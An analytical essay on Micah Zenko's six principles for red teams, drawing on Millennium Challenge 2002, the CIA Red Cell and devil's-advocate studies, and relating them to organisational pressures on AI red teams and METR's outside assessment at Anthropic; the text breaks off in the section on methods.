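# Micah Zenko's six red-teaming principles and their use for AI red teams

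## What the six principles are and what they rest on

A red team is a group that an organisation asks to challenge its plans, assumptions or defences, often by playing an adversary. The name comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Practitioners still call the side that defends, or whose plan is being tested, the blue team. Armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and companies all run red teams, and developers of large AI models adopted both the practice and the term in the early 2020s.

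Micah Zenko, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote *Red Team* (Zenko, 2015) because he could not find a general book on red teaming. *Red Team* traces the practice to the Devil's Advocate, the Vatican official who, from the eleventh century on, argued against candidates for sainthood, and follows it through military raids, hacking and corporate mergers. One chapter sets out six principles for running a red team well.

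The six principles rest on the claim that you can't grade your own homework, as Zenko put it at the Council on Foreign Relations' launch event for his book *Red Team*. He gives three reasons. People who work together long enough come to think alike, however different they were at the start, so hiring a more varied staff helps only for a while. Subordinates keep their doubts to themselves, some because they fear reprisal but more because they think speaking up is pointless. And the people who wrote a plan, or who guard a door, have trouble imagining how it will fail.

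Zenko argues that teaching everyone in an institution to think critically can't replace a special team, because an institution needs its routines and one made up entirely of mavericks would have to reinvent every process. Cancian (2017), in *Red Team*, his review of the book for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, agrees, but finds the argument too brief to persuade critics who would prefer a broad culture of critical thinking. Those critics have some support from *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense. The task force allowed that in rare cases an enterprise encourages challenge so strongly that it acts as its own red team, so Zenko's motto is best read as a claim about most institutions.

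### Three types of red teaming

Two of the three activities Zenko counts as red teaming are simulations and vulnerability probes. In a simulation, people play out a coming event to see how it could go wrong. Before the New York City Marathon, for instance, police commanders and race organisers talk through invented emergencies. At one session, officers who had protected the race for years learned that it had alternate finish lines. In a vulnerability probe, people try to break into a defended building, network or checkpoint to find its weaknesses. US Department of Homeland Security staff did this at six airports and got banned weapons or fake explosives past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

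Alternative analysis, which some practitioners call decision-support red teaming, means questioning the assumptions behind a strategy or a judgement. In a Council on Foreign Relations conference call for students about *Red Team*, Zenko's main example was the Red Cell of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), a unit that picks its own topics and does not have to clear its papers with the agency's other analysts.

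Cancian warns readers that this is wider than the usual military meaning, which covers only seeing a problem as an adversary would. The Defense Science Board had already used the term broadly, including devil's advocates and advisory boards along with teams that play the enemy. Because the principles cover such varied work, advice that suits officers who question a general's campaign plan may not suit red teamers who pick locks.

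### The six principles

In Zenko's wording, with the gist of each (the "target institution" is the organisation, or part of one, whose plans or defences the red team examines):

1. *The boss must buy in.* Unless a senior leader cares about the red team and lets everyone know it, the team will lack money, access and an audience.
2. *Outside and objective, while inside and aware.* The team needs enough distance to escape the target institution's habits of thought, and enough familiarity to know how the place works.
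3. *Fearless skeptics with finesse.* Members should be doubters by temperament who can still put a criticism so that people will listen to it.
4. *Have a big bag of tricks.* The team should fit its methods to the problem in hand, since no two problems are the same.
5. *Be willing to hear bad news and act on it.* An institution that means to file the findings away should not ask for them.
6. *Red team just enough, but no more.* Red teaming exists to improve decisions, and an institution that does too much of it gets nothing else done.

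When the moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations launch asked for the keys to red teaming well, Zenko picked the leader's support, the team's placement and the willingness to act on bad news, none of which concerns the red team's own skill.

Zenko calls the six principles "best practices" in his talks and in the chapter's title, but he opens the chapter with a warning against the phrase. In *Red Team Wisdom From Experts*, he attributes the warning to Gregory Fontenot, a retired colonel who directed the US Army's school for red teamers at Fort Leavenworth. Fontenot advised anyone who hears the words to "run for your lives", and pointed out that best practices had also produced the *Titanic*. In *Red Team*, a review for *Small Wars Journal*, King explains that red teamers cringe at the term because there is no one way to do the work. Following a checklist is also arguably a habit of the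 kind a red team is supposed to question in an institution.

Zenko's principles call for judgement, but this makes them vague. They don't specify how much red teaming is "just enough", or where a team that is both "outside" and "inside" belongs on an organisation chart. After almost any failure, one could find that somebody had breached one of the six, so the principles are hard to refute.

### How Zenko arrived at them

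Zenko spent five years on the book and interviewed more than 200 people in the military, intelligence, homeland security and business. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations launch that the six practices emerged from these interviews. He relied on conversation because he regards red teaming as a social phenomenon that nobody can understand from a distance. Most of the interviewees had never given an interview about this work, and he was struck by how unrehearsed they sounded. He also sat in on several of the New York police exercises and visited Fort Leavenworth five times, where he took the two-week course. He became a certified business war gamer after a two-day course in running exercises where a company's managers play out the moves of its rivals and regulators.

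Interviews of this kind are good for learning how a red team fails, as seen from the inside. A Marine Corps red teamer told Zenko that his team had been like the kids' table, in a separate room in a separate building, which explains why nobody used its work. Interviews are much worse for estimating how often this happens or how much difference any one principle makes. Zenko chose the cases and had no comparison group of similar institutions that ignored the principles.

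General Motors, a case Zenko likes to cite, shows how hard it is to know whether a red team would have helped. A law firm that investigated the company's deadly ignition-switch failure traced it to a culture in which managers told engineers to describe faults in language that played down the danger. The company had no red team, and Zenko told the students on the Council on Foreign Relations call that one might or might not have caught the problem.

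Zenko's informants also have a stake in what they report. He found business the most secretive field he studied, and said at the launch that its consultants "only tell stories of success" and blame the client for everything else. Milder versions of this probably occur in other fields. A red teamer who looks back on a wasted effort will naturally remember a boss who did not listen, and two of the six principles are about such bosses. Zenko also talked to customers, including CIA directors, national security advisers and defence secretaries, who all told him they loved the Red Cell because it made them think differently. That is evidence that they valued the unit, but it leaves open whether the unit improved their decisions.

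### An earlier list from the Pentagon

The Defense Science Board report provides a partial check, since its task force asked the same question twelve years earlier. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best", and the task force listed the typical causes of failure. Some teams do not take the assignment seriously; task force members recalled that they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams themselves. Others lose their independence to the bureaucracy, or are too far removed from the decision for anyone to listen to them. A team that has too little contact with the blue team becomes just another outside critic, and a team that leaks its findings loses the confidence of the leaders it serves. Teams that play an adversary can also fail because they assume the enemy thinks as they do, or because they are too weak to challenge the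 defenders.

The task force then named the ingredients of success, and most of Zenko's principles have a counterpart among them.

| Zenko's principle | Nearest point in the Defense Science Board report |
|---|---|
| The boss must buy in | "Top cover": support from senior levels, sometimes the very top |
| Outside and objective, while inside and aware | Independence, combined with close contact with the blue team |
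| Fearless skeptics with finesse | Unusually careful selection, since many talented people lack the temperament |
| Have a big bag of tricks | No close match |
| Be willing to hear bad news and act on it | A process that takes the findings seriously and allows timely action |
| Red team just enough, but no more | A "deft touch": before the money has gone, but not so early and heavily that promising ideas die |

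The match with Zenko's principles is loose in places. The "deft touch" is mostly about timing, whereas Zenko is concerned with quantity. None of his six principles is specifically about confidentiality or a clear objective. The task force also thought that the culture of the enterprise might matter most, and observed that the organisations most in need of red teaming often have a culture hostile to it.

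This agreement gives the principles some support, but the two lists are not independent. Both draw heavily on people from American defence, and both use the disputed war game Millennium Challenge 2002 as a lesson. The task force, like Zenko, also relied on experienced judgement.

Two programmes that the Defense Science Board task force described are perhaps more informative than the overlap. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a red team to look for weaknesses in its ballistic-missile submarines, and the team was still at work in 2003. The task force credited steady funding, competent people, access to details of the submarine programme and freedom to criticise. The team also answered to a senior official outside that programme's management who could order corrections.

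The missile defence programme had small groups of young engineers try to defeat its systems using commercial parts and no classified information. They completed more than a dozen projects, and several of their devices worked in flight tests. Yet the task force could not tell whether the programme had changed much as a result. The two efforts differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Still, the engineers' skill at finding weaknesses did not ensure that anyone acted on their findings.

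### What AI papers take from the book

AI red teaming means structured attempts to make an AI model, or a system built on one, behave harmfully or fail, so that its developers can correct the fault. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and gave discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as examples (quoted in Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the term fuzzy because the practices and organisations behind it are still taking shape.

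This literature cites Zenko's book as background. Feffer and colleagues cite it once, for the point that the ideas behind red teaming arose centuries ago in war and religion. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, cite it twice, for the statement that red teaming is fundamentally a team exercise and for the view that it should bring technical and non-technical people together. Neither paper sets out the six principles. Majumdar and colleagues also use a text that Zenko recommended at his book launch, the US Army's *Applied Critical Thinking Handbook* from Fort Leavenworth. It is one of their sources for the questions to ask when an AI project is only an idea.

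No known AI source works through the six principles by name, though similar advice does appear. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 people involved in AI red teaming in China, calls for "leadership buy-in", which is almost Zenko's own phrase. The passage does not credit him, and the phrase is so common in management that the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

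Most AI red teaming resembles the vulnerability probe, one of Zenko's three types. Majumdar and colleagues make a related complaint that red teaming has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a hunt for flaws in models. The resemblance is limited because people often disagree about whether an AI model's answer is harmful, whereas everyone agrees that a checkpoint has failed when an inspector carries a fake bomb through it. Feffer and colleagues classed 69 of the 104 papers they surveyed as dealing with this kind of disputed harm.

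If AI red teams mostly run probes, it matters whether Zenko meant his advice for probes, and a remark of his from 2016 is easy to misread on this point. Zenko, in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, written six months after the book came out, said that his findings applied mainly to alternative analysis and had less use for physical or cyber penetration tests. He was speaking of five new observations:

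- leaders see no benefit in hearing challenges;
- ideas are harder to red team than operations;
- an institution finds it harder to examine itself than its rivals;
- organisations everywhere have much the same problems;
- managers need a practical handbook.

The six principles come from interviews with people who do all three kinds of work. To explain why an institution must be ready to act on bad news, Zenko usually cites hired hackers, who always get in, and the companies that pay them and then dismiss what they find.

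## Winning the leader's support and placing the team

Zenko's first two principles cover which leader will support a red team and where in the organisation to place it. The two principles are in tension because a team needs a leader close enough to protect it, but a team that stays close to a leader soon starts doing the leader's ordinary work.

### What the leader's support supplies

Red teaming is rarely an organization's core business. Zenko told students on a Council on Foreign Relations call that companies and military commands regard it as nice to have, and that most never pay for it unless a regulation requires a test or a disaster frightens their industry, as the hacking of the retailer Target did. Someone senior has to want the test even when it can be done for a small sum. Zenko put the price of a two-week attempt to break into a smaller company's computers at about $10,000.

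Red teams have a harder time getting people than money. When General James Amos, the commandant, tried to introduce red teaming in the Marine Corps in 2010, senior officers resisted because they did not want to give up posts or send staff away for training. Amos met this resistance even though he held the highest office in the Corps, so "the boss" in Zenko's first principle has to include the commanders a level or two below the top.

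A leader can also give the team access and time. Red teamers need to see a plan while there is still time to change it. Practitioners call a team that arrives at the last minute a seagull, because it fouls the plan and flies away.

The leader's support probably matters most as a signal to everyone else. A Marine lieutenant colonel told Zenko that he had won every promotion by working out what his boss wanted and doing it before the boss asked. Yet the senior officers Zenko interviewed said they begged people to tell them what was wrong. Both sides may well have been sincere, because a junior officer cannot see what a general privately wants and will keep guessing until the general shows in public that critics are heard and do not suffer for speaking up.

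Support can be missing even when the leader has paid for the exercise. This may first show in scoping, when the two sides settle what the team may test. Zenko said many executives do not want their hired hackers to succeed, so they forbid attacks in business hours, exclude suppliers with weak systems, and allow entry only through two internet addresses between midnight and five in the morning. Some of these limits are reasonable, since a company has to keep trading, but a criminal would ignore them all, and a company that insists on them learns about only a narrow route of attack. A leader can also spoil a test by warning the guards or the computer staff, so a proper team agrees its target with senior people and tells nobody else.

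Other reviews come too late to matter. When the Pentagon announces a large purchase, such as a new long-range bomber, objectors appeal to government auditors, who mostly check that officials followed the correct steps. Zenko said at the Council on Foreign Relations launch that a real red team would ask why the country needs the bomber. He proposed that Congress demand such a review and give it about $5 million and a year, which would put the supporting "boss" outside the department. When a commander openly rejects a review, as General Stanley McChrystal did with a Marine colonel's in Afghanistan, the red team at least knows that it lacks the commander's support.

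### Too far away or too close

The Marines at the "kids' table" sat too far from the decisions, while the Chairman's Action Group, a staff that serves the highest-ranking US military officer, sits too close. The group does some red teaming, but the chairman's daily requests leave it too little time to think. A team can also sit so close to the planners that it adopts their views and helps carry out the mission it was supposed to question.

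The CIA's Red Cell shows how a well-placed team can be drawn into the routine work it was meant to stand apart from. George Tenet, the agency's director, ordered its creation two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and told its founders to find people who thought differently and to "piss off seniors". By the time Zenko described it to the students in 2016, it had 12 or 13 analysts, who served for about two years each and wrote 50 or 60 papers a year. It had become less free to choose its own subjects because other parts of the CIA kept asking it to help with their problems or look over their analysis. The woman who had run the Red Cell told Zenko that it would now "get redder" and do less of this work.

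The British defence ministry's team works in Swindon, well away from the ministry's London headquarters, among people who deal with training and doctrine. It chooses its own subjects and does not clear its papers with anyone. It also turns away anyone who does not intend to use the results, so it can enforce Zenko's first principle itself. Few new teams could be this selective, because it requires having more customers than they can serve. Senior officials changed their plans for a defence white paper after hearing the team's criticism, which suggests that distance does little harm if the right people read the work.

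Israel's military intelligence has a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite is true"), which argues against the prevailing view. The unit belongs to the service whose conclusions it challenges, but it briefs parliament and the prime minister's office as well as generals, so its superiors are not its only audience.

Hired outsiders have no career to protect inside the target institution, but Zenko worries that they have a profit motive to produce a striking result and then leave. Their thinking may also be less independent than it appears. For example, consultants who run business war games for drug companies tend to work only for drug companies, because the subject is so technical, and can come to share the whole industry's assumptions.

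Zenko prefers internal teams whose members serve for a short time, because these members have not given up on the institution and do not need to sell it anything. He calls this a personal preference, and some of his own evidence counts against it. An officer on a short tour must soon go back to work among the people whose plan he criticised, in a system that rewards him for anticipating what they want. Internal teams therefore depend more on a protector than outside teams do, and the protector has to keep supporting them after an unwelcome result.

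### Millennium Challenge 2002

Few red teams have begun with more visible support than the one in Millennium Challenge 2002. US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the exercise because Congress had required it. The exercise was meant to test concepts of fast, high-technology war promoted by Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, who visited the headquarters to endorse it. Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge*, an account adapted from his book, that the exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 personnel at 17 simulation sites and nine training areas.

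Its centrepiece was a war game set in 2007. A blue team of 350, led by Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, played the US forces, and a red team of 90 played a hostile state much like Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, personally chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead the red team because he thought him devious. Van Riper had reason to be wary, because in the previous year's game the controllers had told him that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander never knew where they were. This time the command promised him an honest contest, and Kernan said publicly that red could win.

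Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Once the American fleet was in range, red fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

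Real paratroopers and marines had interrupted their normal training to practise a forced landing as part of the exercise, and they had only 36 hours in which to do it. The landing could not go ahead without a fleet, so Kernan, who recalled that he "didn't have a lot of choice", told the controllers to refloat the ships.

The controllers then restricted red further. They forbade it to shoot at the aircraft carrying blue's troops, ordered it to put its air defences in the open, and refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons. Kernan told him that a real enemy would never have behaved as he had. Van Riper also found that his chief of staff was receiving separate orders about how to deploy red's forces. He told his team to follow the chief of staff, and six days into the exercise he resigned as commander. He stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17 days, while blue achieved most of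 its objectives.

### Van Riper's report

Van Riper (2002) detailed his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. He gave six copies to the command's senior leaders and heard nothing back. Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, requested the report in 2013. Five agencies reviewed the request, and the Pentagon released a censored version eleven years later (National Security Archive, 2024).

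In Zenko's account, Kernan simply refloated the fleet, but Van Riper describes a recalculation. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged the damage. The controllers overruled him and decided that blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A fault in the computer models, discovered afterwards, had stopped blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer removed every hit by such missiles from his count, but this saved only one cruiser, so the fault cannot explain why the total fell to four. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked from the minimum number of ships that blue needed to continue.

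The controllers gave another reason at the time. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that one of them ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. Realism may have played some part, but Kernan's recollection suggests that the landing was the main reason.

Van Riper also says he lost control of his force on 29 July, when the exercise director began sending instructions straight to the person playing red's chief of staff. The stated reason was that blue had not yet created the conditions for its landing, so the controllers had to adjust red's positions to match the live events. In messages that day, they specified which red radars to switch on to draw blue's strikes, and planned to turn them off if the strikes failed. A week later they had red write a script for surrendering two disputed islands, because blue could not gather enough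 force to attack all four.

Van Riper had an interest in making the game look bad, and he saw it only from the red side, but his criticism was more measured than his reputation suggests. He judged each restriction by how much it harmed the test and considered several minor, including three changes to the night-time rules in three days. He also acknowledged that blue might have struggled with the islands because the designers made red too strong. In its own 752-page report, which the public did not see for about a decade, Joint Forces Command conceded his main point that the controllers had constrained red until "the end state was scripted".

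Zenko objects that most tellings of the story rely on Van Riper alone, and he spreads the blame more widely. Congress had made demands that were hard to meet together, lines of authority kept shifting, and Van Riper had set out to discredit concepts that the organisers were determined to prove. When the report came out, Zenko told Jones that its specific criticisms were "devastating". He also said that Van Riper may have missed the full picture, since a fifth of the forces were training with live weapons and needed the fleet to do so realistically.

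Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, think the design made the conflict unavoidable. Anderson had served on the red team. They believe nobody should combine a war game, an experiment and a live exercise, because each spoils the others. If the landing had been a separate event, the fleet could have stayed sunk. They add that the staff who developed the concepts also oversaw the controllers and both teams, and analysed the results. Independent analysts had earlier recommended scrapping the concepts, and the command had replaced those analysts with its own.

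Zenko nevertheless concludes that the exercise was highly useful. Bell called the defeat a "eureka" moment, used its lessons to repel red's later attacks, and by his own estimate later set up at least 20 red teams. But Bell learned those lessons in the first few minutes, before the controllers stepped in. The concepts never faced a comparable test, yet officials announced that the exercise had validated all 11 of them.

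Kernan's early support looks genuine. He picked a formidable opponent and told everyone that the opponent could win. But he had not arranged any way to accept a red victory without cancelling the landing. A leader can guard against this by agreeing beforehand what will happen if red wins early, and by giving control of the rules to someone who is not responsible for the schedule. The Navy's submarine red team had a similar safeguard, since it reported to an official outside the programme's management.

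### AI red teamers and their bosses

Ren and colleagues heard of similar pressure from people who test AI models in China, though they don't compare it to Millennium Challenge. They found their 17 interviewees through social networks and personal introductions. The interviewees' average age was about 26, and only two were women. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and five were university researchers. The study can show how subordinates experience such pressure, but it can't show how common the pressure is, and it includes little of the bosses' perspective.

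The researchers group what they heard under resistance, inertia and "mediocracy", their spelling of mediocrity. Resistance comes largely from timing. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before release, when a serious finding means expensive work and delay. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to save trouble later. In another case, the team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers at first liked the team's false disaster reports and considered using them for publicity. When they realized that the flaw was in the system's basic design, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. As with Kernan's fleet, the trouble began when the red team's success threatened something the managers could not easily change.

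The blue teams also tended to be larger and more senior. On one government project six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

Ren and colleagues present evidence of what they call inertia, which Zenko would call capture. Internal testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, so they try attacks those colleagues have already defended against. One manager told testers to skip any attack already described online, assuming the engineers must have fixed it.

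Mediocrity means doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One tester's job was to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four or five thousand banned terms. An engineer at an online shopping company said that the company did not want to be the least compliant firm in AI safety, and would aim to be "the second least". The leader of a firm like this supports red teaming in the sense of paying for it and wanting it done. To exclude such a case, Zenko's first principle has to require that the leader also wants to know what the red team finds.

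Ren and colleagues recommend bringing red teams in from the start of development, when changes are easy to make. This should reduce resistance, but it would also keep testers in contact with developers for longer, which their interviewees say causes inertia. Ren and colleagues also suggest involving people from outside the organisation, which might offset that effect.

### An outside evaluator inside Anthropic

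METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This was outside assessment rather than red teaming in the strict sense, since METR's staff did not attack a system or play an adversary. The arrangement is still relevant to Zenko's second principle, though METR does not present it that way, because the evaluators were outsiders who could see much of what happened inside the company.

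According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

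Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

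Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up its research would help its competitors, but outsiders cannot check it. The redactions matter more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

Some evidence suggests that METR kept its independence despite its access. It also read a private version of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

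Van Riper had no comparable right to tell the public what his hosts had withheld, and his report stayed secret for more than twenty years. METR's readers, by contrast, knew on the day of publication that important evidence was missing. The redactions made it harder for everyone outside Anthropic to judge METR's conclusions for themselves, but Anthropic's leaders lost nothing because they already had the evidence.

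## Choosing the people and the methods

A red team with a leader's protection and a good place in the organisation still needs members who will speak up. Zenko's third principle is that they should be "fearless skeptics with finesse". His fourth, the "big bag of tricks", is that they should know enough methods to suit whatever they have to test.

### Whom Zenko would recruit

Large institutions tend to lose the mavericks Zenko wants. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations launch that they "get hunted down and killed" because they pose a risk to the institution. He cited a long-running survey in which Army colonels about to become generals score unusually low on openness to new ideas compared with the American public. Zenko thinks this happens because a peacetime army wants steady people who know its doctrine. Mavericks who last in an institution usually have a senior sponsor.

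Many red teamers told Zenko that the best recruit is a "terminal colonel", an officer who knows the institution thoroughly but will never become a general and so has no reason to impress anyone. The favourite of the head of the British defence ministry's team, however, was a 20-year-old American student who worked there for a summer. She didn't know the officers' ranks and didn't care, and her criticism led officials to change their plans for the white paper.

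Neither the colonel nor the student had a career to protect. On the Council on Foreign Relations call, Zenko said most people can't red team because they care too much about their careers and the impression they make. If so, an institution can get some of the fearlessness it needs by choosing people who are about to leave or by protecting those who stay, and it has less need to find people who are naturally fearless.

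Temperament probably matters more when the job is to play an attacker. Zenko told The Parallax around the time his book came out that some excellent programmers and network administrators can't do it because they can't imagine harming their colleagues (*Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*). Companies that break into buildings for a living therefore test their recruits. One test is to get to the top of a construction site, take a photograph and come back without getting caught.

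Zenko also distrusts teams made up of specialists. None of the first ten or so members of the CIA's Red Cell was an expert on terrorism, although the attacks of September 11 had prompted its creation. The founders believed that experts, who know every detail of their subject, are the least likely to notice when something breaks with the past. When a group in Washington planned to recruit mostly China experts to predict China's reaction to a shift in American policy towards East Asia, Zenko suggested adding people who had studied authoritarian governments, the rise of great powers, or even Albania, which had once resembled Maoist China. A team with no experts would waste time on ideas that specialists had good reason to reject, so his advice makes most sense as a case for mixed teams.

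### Finesse and short tours

Criticism can offend its recipient, as when General McChrystal rejected a Marine colonel's review in Afghanistan and accused him of trying to tell a general how to run his war. Zenko thinks some red teamers should never meet the institution they target. He told The Parallax that hackers shouldn't brief a company's security chief, because they tend to be arrogant about their own skill and dismissive of the computer staff they have just beaten. A "terminal colonel," who expects no further promotion, may also be too blunt. In such cases an intermediary should present the findings, ideally with screenshots or video of what the team did.

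An intermediary can also soften the message too much. General Motors' managers did something like this when they told engineers which words to use when describing faults. It is probably safest for the intermediary to choose the tone and the red team to check the content.

The leader has to tell a maverick from a crank. Zenko's test is whether someone could act on the critic's advice, since a crank knows what is wrong but ignores the limits on a leader's time and money. This test is a little unfair to critics who are right that a whole plan is mistaken but have no quick remedy. Zenko himself says a red team should not write the replacement plan, because it would become attached to its own work.

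He also believes nobody should red team forever. Members of Ipcha Mistabra, the Israeli unit that argues against the prevailing view, stay two or three years. They have to doubt everything, but tactfully enough that generals and ministers keep listening, which one former briefer found exhausting. Majumdar and colleagues trace the unit to the 1973 Yom Kippur War, before which Israeli analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. They say the popular story of a "tenth man", who must disagree whenever nine colleagues agree, is partly an invention of the film *World War Z*.

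Zenko's other reason for short tours is that permanent red teamers forget how the institution works. Red teamers who return to ordinary jobs keep some of their new habits, though he admits that the effect wears off.

### Whether the skill can be taught

Cancian complains that the book never settles whether red teaming is an innate gift or a skill anyone can learn. Zenko praises the Army's school at Fort Leavenworth for teaching critical thinking, but he also describes the red teamers he meets as born mavericks. Ten years later, in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, Zenko (2025) says that "(nearly) anyone" can become proficient with training.

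By then Zenko was a partner at McChrystal Group, the consultancy founded by the general who had rejected the Marine colonel's review. He ran red team exercises for its clients, so he had a commercial reason to think the skill could be taught. He was also writing about helping leaders make decisions, and explicitly set aside the work of hackers and people who break into buildings. His two positions are easier to reconcile if most people can learn to question a strategy but far fewer can imitate an intruder convincingly.

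Some of the exercises taught at Leavenworth also reduce the need for courage. In one, called weighted anonymous feedback, people write down their ideas, rate one another's from one to five on cards, and add up the scores. Nobody knows whose idea is whose, and the boss can't sway the others by speaking first. Zenko, who has led such sessions, says that the youngest and most junior person almost always has the best ideas. That is only his impression, but if it is even roughly right, many institutions already employ good critics who keep quiet.

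In *Friendly Fire*, a review of Zenko's book for *War on the Rocks*, Hoffman (2015) worries that training specialist red teamers will lead commanders to stop thinking hard about their options because they expect the red team to do it for them. The Marine Corps was teaching about 20 people to be red teamers, while roughly 400 future commanders and planners passed through its schools each year. Hoffman, who had worked with the Corps for nearly 30 years, asks why the 20 should matter more and says he would rather have better commanders.

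Zenko said at the book launch that the founders of the Leavenworth school had also wanted at first to change how all officers thought, and turned to training specialists when this proved impossible. That doesn't refute Hoffman's point about commanders leaning on the specialists, but neither he nor Zenko has any measurements of this.

### What became of "Red Team University"

The Leavenworth school was officially called the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies. The U.S. Army (2014) dates its founding to 2006, though most accounts say 2004. It grew out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, after a Pentagon team concluded that commanders had failed to question their own assumptions. Officers read military classics alongside psychology and anthropology, and visited an art museum to think about Mark Rothko's paintings. The longest course Zenko described lasted 16 weeks.

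In October 2020 the school's director announced that the Army would withdraw the school's $2.5 million budget a year later. He said that the Department of Defense would then have no way to train red teamers, according to Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020). The Marine Corps had already closed its own school at Quantico. In September 2025 the Army formally removed red team posts from its divisions, as Garri Hendell reports in The Forge, an Australian defence journal.

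People who knew the school disagree about why it closed. Red Team Thinking, a company that sells this kind of training, blames the first Trump administration, which had little interest in dissent and had taken money from the Pentagon for a border wall. Coffee or Die Magazine points out that the Army was also closing other units from the counterinsurgency years to prepare for war with Russia or China. Hendell agrees that the change of enemy mattered, and adds that soldiers in peacetime barracks mostly have well-defined tasks that give a red team little to question.

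In *On Red Team's Closure*, a graduate writing as logos52 calls the decision "100% justified". The graduate argues that the exercises assumed busy leaders had time to behave like a think tank and often slowed decisions down, and would have kept about a fifth of the programme. The closure shows how easily red teaming loses its budget, but it leaves open whether the training worked, because none of these writers compares graduates' decisions with those of other officers.

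### Assigned and genuine dissent

If an institution can't find a natural sceptic, it can tell somebody to act as one. Psychologists have studied this for decades by appointing a devil's advocate, a group member told to argue against the favoured view. Charles Schwenk pooled the results of such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) say that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise say that the technique had improved on taking expert advice without argument.

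Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health (2018). Each participant had to decide on compensation in a case and learned that two other people also preferred a low sum. A third person either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both conditions because Nemeth had programmed them in advance.

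Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly came up with further support for the view they already held.

The participants in that study did not know what the devil's advocate believed, which might have explained the result. Nemeth and her colleagues checked this in a second experiment, published in 2001. Some participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know the advocate's view. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Participants did better with a genuine dissenter than with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, even the one who believed the assigned position, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect. Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice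 for Better Decision Making* that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic and Nemeth compared one with a critic who really disagreed. Role-played criticism is better than none, but a leader who knows of a sincere doubter should put that person on the team. The findings support Zenko's preference for sceptics by temperament, but are less encouraging for a unit like Ipcha Mistabra, whose members must argue the opposite case whatever they think, and whose audience knows this.

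It is uncertain how far either result applies to a working red team. Participants in Nemeth's compensation study spent one session on a case unrelated to their jobs, whereas a red team may have months to gather evidence against a plan its audience cares about. Sincerity should also matter much less in a vulnerability probe, because a successful break-in exposes a weakness whatever the tester thought beforehand.

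### Fitting the method to the target

Cancian explains that Zenko uses "bag of tricks" to mean simple attacks more than clever ones, because the best computer red teamers take care to use only simple techniques that a real adversary could manage. Van Riper did much the same in Millennium Challenge 2002, when he relied on messengers and explosive boats.

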